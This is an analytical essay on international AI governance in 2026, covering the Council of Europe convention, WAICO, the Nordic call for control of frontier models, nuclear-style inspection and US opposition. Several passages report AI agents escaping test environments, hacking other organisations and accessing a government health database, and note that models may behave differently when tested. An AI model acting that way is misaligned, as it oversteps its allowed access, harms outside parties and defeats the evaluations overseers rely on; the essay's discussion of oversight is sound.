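Tammsaar hoped that Geneva would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). He was referring to the 1945 conference in San Francisco where 50 countries completed the UN Charter. The delegates in Geneva had two days and no draft to work from, whereas those in San Francisco negotiated for two months over a draft that the great powers had prepared.

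The best reply to the critics is that binding international rules have often developed from shared science and a shared vocabulary. Chatham House compares the Dialogue of Dialogues to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the World Health Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose histories support this reply to different degrees.

Climate change is the closest match. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and countries signed a climate convention in 1992. International health rules also show why agreement on the science matters. Governments held their first conference on controlling epidemics in 1851 but did not agree on a lasting convention until 1892, partly because delegates disagreed about how cholera spread. Aviation is a poor example because governments founded the civil aviation organisation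 by treaty in 1944, before it developed most of its technical standards.

Even the climate parallel is weaker than it looks. Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to dispute the findings later. No government approves the AI Panel's report, so its scientists can work faster and more freely, but the United States can ignore their conclusions without contradicting anything it has accepted. Evidence about AI is also harder to get. A climate scientist can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission, whereas much of what matters about an unreleased AI model is known only to its developer.

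AI is also moving much faster. Four years passed between the founding of the IPCC and the climate convention. If the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete kept doubling every seven months, the slower end of the Panel's range, it would grow more than 100-fold in that time. The 1992 convention also set no binding limits on any country's emissions. Those came with the Kyoto Protocol, which entered into force in 2005 without the United States. The climate precedent therefore supports the claim that shared science can prepare the way for a treaty, but gives little reason to expect one soon or to expect the most important country to join.

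The case for a shared vocabulary is stronger because it requires less political agreement. Chatham House expects the UN's work to be most effective among countries outside the US–China rivalry, so shared definitions could be adopted there first. American and Chinese officials still have to decide which AI incidents to report through their new channel, and a definition that most other governments already used might eventually help them do so.

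## The case for treaties and a new international institution

Supporters of a treaty can point to how quickly governments can abandon voluntary arrangements. The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration under President Biden and refused to sign the Paris Statement fifteen months later under President Trump. The Trump administration also stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing, and Britain had no treaty to invoke in response. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the administration lifted the block on 11 October 2026.

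Competition can lead companies to break their promises too. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and a company that signed in good faith may reconsider when a competitor is weeks away from releasing a stronger model.

A treaty binds the state, so a new government stays bound until it formally withdraws. If the treaty requires each state to regulate its developers, a cautious company knows that its competitors in other member states face the same rule. The parties can also pay a permanent staff to check compliance, which no summit host has done for the promises made at Seoul.

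The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched during the UN General Assembly's session in September 2025, asked governments to agree on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. It wanted the agreement in operation, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* reports that the campaign thought such an agreement needed clear prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. With less than a month left, governments have made no such agreement, although there is a human rights convention, a new organisation in Shanghai and an appeal for an institution that has not yet been created.

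### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024, and CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The drafters wanted to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their typical case is an algorithm rejecting someone's claim for benefits, rather than a model that could help build a weapon.

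Article 30 of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2024) opens the treaty to the Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and the non-member states that helped to write it, such as the United States, Canada and Japan. Other countries can join only once the convention is in force, and only if every party consents to inviting them (Article 31). China and India did not help to write it, so a single party could keep either of them out.

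Each party must adopt or keep measures that make AI activities consistent with human rights. People affected by a decision should get enough information to contest it and a way to complain (Article 14). Article 16, the most relevant to frontier AI, requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing risks and, "where appropriate", to require testing before a system is first used. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

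A government could rely on Article 16 of the convention to make developers test, before every release, whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Another government could decide that such tests were not appropriate, and it would be hard to prove that it had broken the convention, because the text doesn't set a danger threshold or prohibit any specific capability.

For frontier models, the treatment of private companies matters more. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, Article 3 requires each party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. A party can do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, but may change its declaration at any time. So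 one party could regulate its developers by statute while another relied mainly on lighter measures.

Article 3 also contains three exclusions:

- Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is outside it too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

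The research exclusion would exempt much of what worries people about frontier AI, because a model can become dangerous long before anyone outside the company uses it. But the exception to that exclusion could bring some tests under the convention. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. A lawyer could argue that the convention covers a test from which agents can reach other people's private data, because the test threatens those people's rights.

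### Reports instead of inspectors

The convention leaves most of the checking to the parties. Each must have an effective and independent oversight mechanism at home (Article 26). It must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that (Article 24). The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes amicably. It has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. If two parties disagree, they are to seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice (Article 29).

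The obligations would still bind a new government after an election. If it disliked them, it would have to give formal notice, but it could leave the treaty in little more than three months (Article 35). The treaty therefore offers some protection against neglect but very little against a government determined to leave.

The convention was not yet in force in mid-2026. The EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe lists 19 states that had signed without ratifying, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine. Albania became the twentieth when it signed on 15 June, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

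Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force (Article 30). It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member of the Council of Europe. In June the convention therefore needed four more ratifications.

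France, Germany and the other EU countries are not on the list of signatories because the EU signed as a bloc, and under EU law an agreement that the EU concludes also binds its members. The three required ratifications by Council of Europe members will probably come from countries outside the EU, 15 of which had signed by mid-June. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay, none of which has a frontier developer, could together bring the convention into force. Its entry into force would be legally significant, but American ratification would matter far more for frontier models.

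### WAICO

Like the convention's signatories, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) includes only one of the two leading AI powers, in its case China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states among the signatories. No G7 or EU country signed.

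The ministry's wording leaves some doubt about whether the 29 include China. Tatar-inform, a Russian news agency, counts "Russia, China and 27 other states". Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Qianlong, a Beijing news site. That makes 37, but the Chinese government counted 38 founding members in November. Either one more country signed after July, or the original 29 did not include China.

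At least two signatories, China and Russia, took further steps after signing, although China's foreign ministry described the signatories as founding members from the first day. On 6 November, the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress decided to ratify the agreement, according to the text published by Beijing Daily. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify, the business newspaper Yicai reported. The Russian government then accepted the agreement by decree and told its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the treaty's records as its depositary.

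It is less clear whether WAICO legally exists yet. Klerk.ru, a Russian site for accountants, says the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. On 9 November, Guo was still describing preparations to set up the organisation. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a meeting of its members in Beijing that month as its first summit. Governments often hold preparatory meetings before a founding treaty takes effect, so the meeting does not prove that WAICO legally exists.

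A government that joins an international organisation usually accepts duties towards it, such as paying a share of the budget, but doesn't thereby give it authority over what happens in the country's laboratories. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to give the World Health Organization an opinion on whether using nuclear weapons is lawful. The judges reasoned that international organisations have only the powers their members have given them, expressly or by implication, and that the WHO's powers didn't cover this question. To regulate AI, WAICO would likewise need its founding agreement or a later treaty to give it the power to set rules that its members must enforce.

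None of the announced functions suggests such a power. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru adds exchanges of technology, coordination of national strategies, and joint research and teaching. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the signing describes the organisation's aims and gives its seat as Shanghai, but mentions no voting rule, budget or power to inspect. Guo said the work would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the global South.

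WAICO could still influence developers. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without having authority. If WAICO agreed on a standard for recording safety tests, and its members' governments then bought only systems that met it, companies would have a commercial reason to comply even where no law required it. Such standards can spread without rival powers' consent, although Sajid (2026), in *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry*, describes how Washington and Beijing already compete for influence over AI governance.

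The members themselves have so far asked for access more than control. At the Beijing summit, Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for affordable access to models and computing power for all countries. They also wanted the military use of AI taken seriously as a danger. None of these requests includes inspections of Chinese laboratories, the only ones among the members close to the frontier.

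### The September call

Two Nordic leaders made the most direct appeal for a body that could check frontier models. One of them, Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, argued on 16 September 2026 that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced (as quoted in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Elon Musk of xAI, had called for slower development.

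Støre and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal at the UN five days later. The original text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
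2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

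The first demand is addressed to companies, but only governments can make a test mandatory for all of them. The demand addressed to governments is for common standards and does not mention a law. The third demand is also cautious, since a government could comply by exploring an idea for years without acting on it.

Twenty-two people signed the call at its launch. Two were from Finland and one was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, so the list covers 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan signed both the call and the WAICO agreement. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because another had joined or because Finland was counted twice. The call remains open to other leaders.

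The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the launch list, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Nearly all frontier developers are based in these four countries. France has still shown interest in the issue. In November the Élysée published its own Paris Call, which describes building safe and secure AI as a "common responsibility".

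Guterres welcomed the initiative on the day of its launch and repeated its request that member states explore creating an institution. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), he also welcomed a new brief on AI safety and the loss of human control by the UN's Scientific Panel. He encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to work with the Panel, which could supply some of the evidence an institution would need.

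The text gives the proposed body one specific task when a model crosses a threshold, which is to convene states. A case might run like this:

1. A developer's tests suggest that its new model can break into the control systems of a power grid without human help.
2. The institution compares the result with a threshold that governments agreed on beforehand.
3. Its experts repeat the test, if the developer and its home government let them.
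4. The institution calls governments to a meeting, where they decide what to do.

The call gives that meeting no power to stop the developer and does not specify who would declare that a model had crossed the line. An early warning would still be useful because other governments could, for instance, patch their power grids before the model's release instead of learning about the danger from a company's blog afterwards.

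In an open letter on 13 October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal. They want an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. Developers would at first isolate such models from outside networks, under independent oversight. This rule is easier to check than a general duty to build safe AI, because an inspector can establish whether a test computer is connected to the internet. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. His view is compatible with this proposal, since containment standards are meant to prevent engineering failures.

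A harder objection is that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on, as Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, warned. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This would probably be faster, but it would depend on the American government's willingness to prosecute its own leading companies, and a later government could stop doing so. A state can enforce its existing laws while it negotiates a treaty, so his argument works better as a warning against waiting than as a case against an international body.

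### What a nuclear-style inspector would look for

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A country under full safeguards declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors measure samples, compare the results with the country's records, and install seals and cameras. If plutonium is missing, the country has to explain where it went.

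The agency gained these powers in stages. Its founding statute let it inspect projects it had assisted, and others at the request of the countries involved. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, added a general duty to accept inspection. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it declared. Governments responded in 1997 with a model agreement for wider access, which each country can accept or decline. If an AI agency followed this precedent, governments would still be negotiating over what its staff may see long after they founded it.

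The two technologies also differ in what there is to inspect.

| Question | Nuclear safeguards | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors count? | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, and the work that data centres do with them |
| How much is dangerous? | About 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb | No agreed amount, and better methods reduce the computing power that a given ability needs |
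| How does a theft show up? | Material is missing | The original model is still there after someone copies it |
| What does a violation look like? | A hidden plant or diverted material | Possibly the same building and chips as a permitted project |

Chips are the closest match to uranium. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. The buildings that house them are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could track chips from the factory to the data centre and count them there, but that would not show what the chips had been used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they were training. A developer would give inspectors its account of the training run, and they could repeat parts of the run to check that account against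 the saved records.

Such a system would be good at detecting large undeclared training runs. It would be much less useful after training, because a finished model runs on far fewer chips and its weights fit on a few portable drives. Inspectors would also have to test what the model can do, and the UN's Scientific Panel has warned that models may behave differently when they detect a test, a problem nuclear inspectors don't face with plutonium. Inspection would also expose trade secrets, and possibly security flaws, to staff from rival countries.

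### Who would have to agree

The nuclear comparison is weakest on whether the leading countries would consent to inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection, but exempts the five it recognises as nuclear powers, which also hold the Security Council vetoes. The other countries accepted this partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. An AI treaty on the same terms would require inspections in countries such as Finland and Kenya but not in the United States. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading countries, which have the most to lose from inspection.

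The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent in this respect. It entered into force in 1997, applies the same prohibitions to every party, and includes both the United States and China. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, so governments have already accepted foreign inspectors inside commercial companies. A party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, although none did so in the convention's first 25 years. But many governments saw little military use for chemical weapons by the time they agreed to these terms, whereas the United States and China regard frontier AI as militarily useful.

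Enforcing an AI treaty through the UN Security Council would require the consent of the United States and China a second time, after they had agreed to join. When the IAEA's governing board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the matter to the Security Council. If an AI agency did the same, either country could accept inspections and still veto the response to its own violation. A treaty could avoid this by attaching automatic consequences to violations, such as losing access to chips from the other parties, but a leading AI power would have to accept that clause without knowing which country would violate the treaty first.

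The governments behind the September call could begin without either power, because a state can regulate data centres on its own territory, whoever owns them. In 2025, OpenAI announced plans for large data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, both of which signed the call. Both countries could require any company training a frontier model there to declare the training run and admit inspectors. A company that objected could train in its home country instead, so the first inspections would do more to test the method than to restrain the strongest developers.

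## The case against international authority over AI

Since 2025 the United States government has argued that each state should make its own decisions about AI, while governments that back a treaty, a UN process or a new inspection agency want states to make some of those decisions together. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*.

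Kratsios's argument is partly economic. He told the Council that broad regulation stifles innovation, centralises power and makes AI more likely to be used for tyranny. He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he warned that fear could keep the world from using AI, as it had with nuclear power. He added that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the market.

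The administration also fears that rivals would write the rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The administration would rather set standards in practice, by getting other countries to build on American technology.

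The democratic argument is stronger. Kratsios told the Council in September 2026 that the "American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," and he advised other governments to do the same for their own people (Anews, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026). Americans who dislike a federal law on AI can vote against the members of Congress who passed it, but they cannot vote out the staff of an international agency. This objection is weaker for an ordinary treaty, which the president can ratify only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and strongest for a body that could make new rules for its members after they had joined.

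### The vote on the Scientific Panel

When the General Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the Scientific Panel's 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

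The Assembly appointed the Panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. No vote was recorded for the other 72 members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions and his role in managing a state-owned bank. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called for a vote. Spain answered the sovereignty argument by saying that AI makes states interdependent and that none of them can build the necessary rules alone.

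The American objection is legally weak, because the UN Charter lets the Assembly create subsidiary bodies and the Panel cannot regulate anyone. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel could lead to. Kratsios said in September 2026 that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". Supporters of the Dialogue expect a similar outcome, arguing that binding rules often develop from shared science, but they would welcome it. India supports the Panel but also wants to limit it. Its UN ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), told the co-chairs in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* that their work must stay within the mandate governments had agreed.

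### Geneva, New York and Shenzhen

The United States missed the launch event in New York in September 2025, but a White House adviser spoke at the first Dialogue in July 2026. According to 观察者网, the *Christian Science Monitor* reported that Washington sent only an assistant-secretary-level official from the Commerce Department to that week's UN meetings on AI. Linda Bonyo, who founded a legal organisation in Kenya, told the newspaper that people used to hold online meetings in the afternoon, East African time, so that Americans could attend, but now hold them in the morning to suit China.

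The Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which called the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's mandate because it spreads expertise that people could use for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Kratsios again opposed any global regulator. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose companies such a regulator would supervise, asked the Council for international cooperation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

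Their request is hard to reconcile with the claim that common rules would hold American companies back. Kratsios could reply that established companies can afford to comply with rules that would keep smaller competitors out, which is close to what he said in New Delhi.

President Trump took the same position on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies. He called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" need careful management. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI," he said, using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" a day earlier, and a day later Trump announced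 that he and Xi would make some joint guardrails.

### What Washington has accepted

The United States has joined international work on AI under presidents of both parties. CSIS points out that in Trump's first term it endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Under President Biden, it led the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

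The change of president does not fully explain the US position. The Trump administration was already in office in August 2025, when the United States joined the consensus on resolution 79/325, which created the Panel and the Dialogue. It asked for a vote only almost six months later, on the list of scientists. Joining the consensus had not committed the United States to supporting the Panel. In February its delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which does not rule out supporting a different one.

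The United States has been more accommodating in other parts of the UN. In the Assembly session that opened in September 2025, it joined the consensus on a cybersecurity resolution. In its *Explanation of vote*, it also recognised the significance of the Global Mechanism, the permanent forum for UN talks on that subject, but insisted that the forum must not add "exorbitant costs" to the budget. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency set up a working group on international standards for AI agents. An agency official said the American government had not joined the group but had approved its creation.

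In practice, the US government accepts technical standards, security talks and deals with partners it chooses, but resists universal bodies that might acquire authority over frontier models. The administration seems to care more about who writes the rules than about whether there are any, since guardrails agreed with China could restrict American developers as much as a UN rule would.

### Arguments from outside the administration

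Some people who do not share the administration's politics have reasons to reach a similar conclusion. One is that authoritarian governments could capture an international body. CSIS notes that many developing countries want states to have more influence over the Panel, and that this raises questions about how non-democratic states would use it. The UN cybercrime convention is a precedent. In 2019 Russia won a General Assembly vote, 79 to 60, to begin drafting it, despite American and European opposition. The Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and human rights groups warned that governments could use its powers against journalists and dissidents.

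But the United States and its allies had stayed in those negotiations, and they secured human rights safeguards and a shorter list of crimes. The text would probably have been worse if they had walked out. The danger of capture is therefore a good reason to refuse a bad treaty, but not to stay away while others write it. CSIS expects China to step in where Washington withdraws at the UN.

Another argument is that governments could commit to rules before they understand the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can still change its course easily but know too little about its harms to choose the right controls. By the time they know enough, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. He advised governments to prefer decisions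 that are easy to reverse.

Treaties are usually hard to reverse. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, which made sense before automated cars were on sale. Its parties had to amend it to allow for these cars, and the amendments took effect in 2016 and 2022. AI changes faster than cars do. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, observes that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams.

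The European Union has already had to adjust its AI rules. It passed its AI Act in 2024 and two years later postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues. The EU can amend its own laws, but if a worldwide treaty had contained the same deadlines, it would have needed the consent of governments on other continents to change them.

Drafters can reduce the risk of outdated rules by making the technical parts of a treaty easy to update. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing parties can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its lists. The change binds every party without a new ratification. An AI treaty could adjust its danger thresholds in the same way, but this could bind a government to a threshold it had voted against, which would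 strengthen the objection from sovereignty.

One argument against international authority is that if all countries follow the same rule and it is wrong, no country can show that a different rule works better. At present the EU relies on a statute and the United States mainly on voluntary arrangements, so each could learn from the other's mistakes. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic case for such variety in 1932, when he wrote that a single American state could serve as a laboratory for new policies.

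Learning from experiments requires someone to compare the results, and the Scientific Panel found that governments rarely measure whether their AI rules work. A shared definition of an AI incident would make the comparison much easier, so some coordination would help the experiments. Brandeis also attached the condition that a state could try its policy "without risk to the rest of the country", and the analogy with frontier AI is weak on this point.

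### Harm that crosses borders

On the day Kratsios told the Security Council that each country should regulate for its own people, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Australian parliament can regulate AI in Australian hospitals, but OpenAI is in California. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told the Council that no member could contain the threat alone and that it "does not respect the borders we defend" (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

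Local rules work well when the harm and the regulator are in the same place. If an algorithm wrongly rejects applications for housing benefit in Oslo, Norwegian officials can investigate it and switch it off. They have far less power over a model that escapes from a laboratory abroad, or that helps someone abroad start an epidemic. Foreign regulators don't answer to the Norwegians put at risk, so Kratsios's democratic argument favours giving those Norwegians some say.

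Governments can agree on how to deal with cross-border harm without creating a global regulator. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The United States sought protection, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state has the right to let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another, and it ordered controls on the smelter.

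AI would be a harder case than Trail, where the fumes came from a known chimney over many years and money could compensate the farmers. An escaped agent may be difficult to trace, and no payment would make up for an epidemic. A rule that applies only after the damage is therefore not enough, and the countries at risk have an interest in what a developer does before release.

### The American offer

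Instead of common rules, the United States offers to oversee its own companies and supply other countries with American technology. According to Tanner and colleagues, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. It explicitly avoids any licence requirement. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Other countries benefit if American officials find a dangerous flaw, but they must trust those officials to look for the dangers that matter abroad, such as unsafe answers in Swahili.

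The offer of technology is more generous. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced new AI programmes at several American trade and development finance agencies to help poorer countries pay for American systems. A new Peace Corps initiative, the Tech Prosperity Corps, will send volunteers with technical skills to help public services use AI. Another will connect partner countries' own AI companies with American suppliers. Together these programmes cover much of what the Group of 77 requested in Geneva, and some of the support comes from agencies that already lend money, whereas the UN's global fund for AI is still a proposal.

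Closer partners can join Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed another declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

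None of these arrangements gives a foreign government a say in how an American laboratory tests its next model, or guarantees that the government can keep using the current one. Speaking in New Delhi about the infrastructure American companies sell abroad, Kratsios said, "They build it; it's yours." Four months later, two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of a US government order (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A country that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre could keep using it during another such order, but a bank that depends on a closed model hosted in the United States could not.

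## Which countries have a seat, and which ones need one

A government may need a seat in an AI forum because a rule would fail without it, or because others' decisions will affect its people. A limit on training dangerous models is of little use unless the few countries where companies train them accept it. The second reason applies to every country, because an escaped or misused model could harm people anywhere.

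At the launch of WAICO in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO launched with 29 founding members. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's phrase "two AI superpowers" suggests the opposite view, that two seats matter far more than the rest.

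### Who belongs to which forum

The table covers each forum's members or, if it has none, the countries that signed its text or may attend. Each population share is the sum of the UN's 2025 estimates for those countries, divided by a world total of about 8.2 billion and rounded to the nearest five percentage points. Where the EU has joined, the share includes all 27 member states, except in the G7 row, which counts only the seven member countries.

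| Forum | US | China | EU | India | Brazil | Large African states | Number of states | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Yes | No | Takes part | Guest in 2026 | Guest in 2026 | Egypt and Kenya, guests in 2026 | 7 | 10% |
| US–China talks | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | None | 2 | 20% |
| Network of AI testing institutes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Kenya | 9, plus the EU | 15% |
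| Council of Europe convention (signatories, June 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | None | 20, plus the EU | 15% |
| WAICO | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa | 37 | 40% |
| New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya | 90 | 75% |
| Global Dialogue (may attend) | Yes | Yes | Takes part | Yes | Yes | Nigeria and all others | 193 | Nearly 100% |

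Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, with more than 230 million people, appears only in the last row. It endorsed the declarations of the first three AI summits and belongs to the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima Process.

The WAICO row uses the list of 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy. The Chinese government now says there are 38. SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's population, but their national populations add up to only about 40%, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. If India joined, the share would rise to nearly 60%.

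China has tried to recruit more widely. In October it invited the European Commission to join, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, citing a Brussels publication. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said China hoped the United States would join too, according to an article summarised in UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

### Seven in everything, 118 in nothing

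The best-known figures on exclusion come from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024. This body was a group of experts that Guterres had appointed the year before. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention (2022–24)
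- the 2022 ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a group made up mostly of rich democracies
- the G7's Hiroshima Process (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024)

Seven countries took part in all of the AI governance initiatives that the United Nations report examined, 21 took part in only one, and 118 took part in none. The absent countries included 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every country in the Western group had joined at least one. Nine of the absent countries ranked among the top 60 AI nations. The report argued that equity requires more voices in decisions about how to govern AI.

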